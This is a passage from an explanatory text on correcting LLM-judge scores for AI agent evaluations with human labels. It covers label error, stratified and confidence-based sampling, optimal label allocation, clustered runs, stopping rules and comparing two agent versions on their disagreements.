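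The method also assumes that human labels are correct. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone-operating agents, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average before discussing their differences. Random labelling errors make the corrected score less precise, and errors that mostly go one way bias it. If the shop's reviewers overlooked a tenth of the failures, 3.6% of all runs would wrongly count as successes, and labelling more runs in the same way wouldn't remove this bias.

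### Choosing which runs people label

Reviewers often want to review the runs where the judge is least sure, but the correction will be wrong if they treat these runs as a random sample. Suppose the judge also reports its confidence in its verdict on each of the shop's 10,000 runs.

| Judge's confidence | Runs | False passes | False fails | Judge's pass rate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
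| Confident | 8,000 | 8.75% | 2.5% | 6.25 points |

If people label only the unsure runs and subtract 15 points from the total, they get 57% instead of 64%. They need to label runs from both groups and weight each group's correction by its share of the runs, which gives 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 8 points. More generally, a team can give runs different chances of being labelled if it knows those chances, none of them is zero, and it weights each labelled run by the inverse of its chance.

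The most efficient plan is to label each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its human-minus-judge differences. In this example, that means labelling unsure runs at about twice the rate of confident ones, so about 66 of the 200 labels go to unsure runs and 134 to confident ones. This lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.8. Splitting the labels evenly would be no better than a simple random sample, because it leaves too few labels for the much larger confident group.

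The gains were also modest in the two studies of agents. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, random sampling had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal plan. On R-Judge, Merad and colleagues found that dividing the conversations by subject, such as finance or programming, worked at least as well as using the judge's stated confidence. A sensible approach is to label a random sample first, see where the judge makes mistakes, and then label more runs there while still checking some of every kind. As a rule of thumb, Merad and colleagues want at least 50 labels in each group before relying on the usual formula for the interval.

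A team should not correct the judge's verdicts with the same human labels it used to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge will probably be more accurate on those runs than on new ones. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a team that has run 1,000 tasks ten times each should sample whole tasks, or at least allow for this similarity when it calculates the standard error.

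The team should also decide in advance when to stop labelling. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculates a 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, so an evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Intervals designed for repeated checking contained it at every check in 99.5% of the simulations, but they were wider.

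To compare two versions of an agent, people can skip the cases where both versions do the same thing. Suppose the shop runs both on 1,000 cases, and in 900 of them both leave the database in the same state and tell the customer the same thing. In each of those 900, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the result doesn't affect the comparison. Labelling the other 100 shows which version did better on the whole set, whereas a random sample of 100 would include only about ten of them.

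When there are too many differing cases to label them all, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) allows a judge to suggest which ones people should check. The choice of a case must not depend on its human verdict, and every differing case must have some chance of being chosen. Under these conditions, the comparison remains valid even if a bad judge wastes labels.
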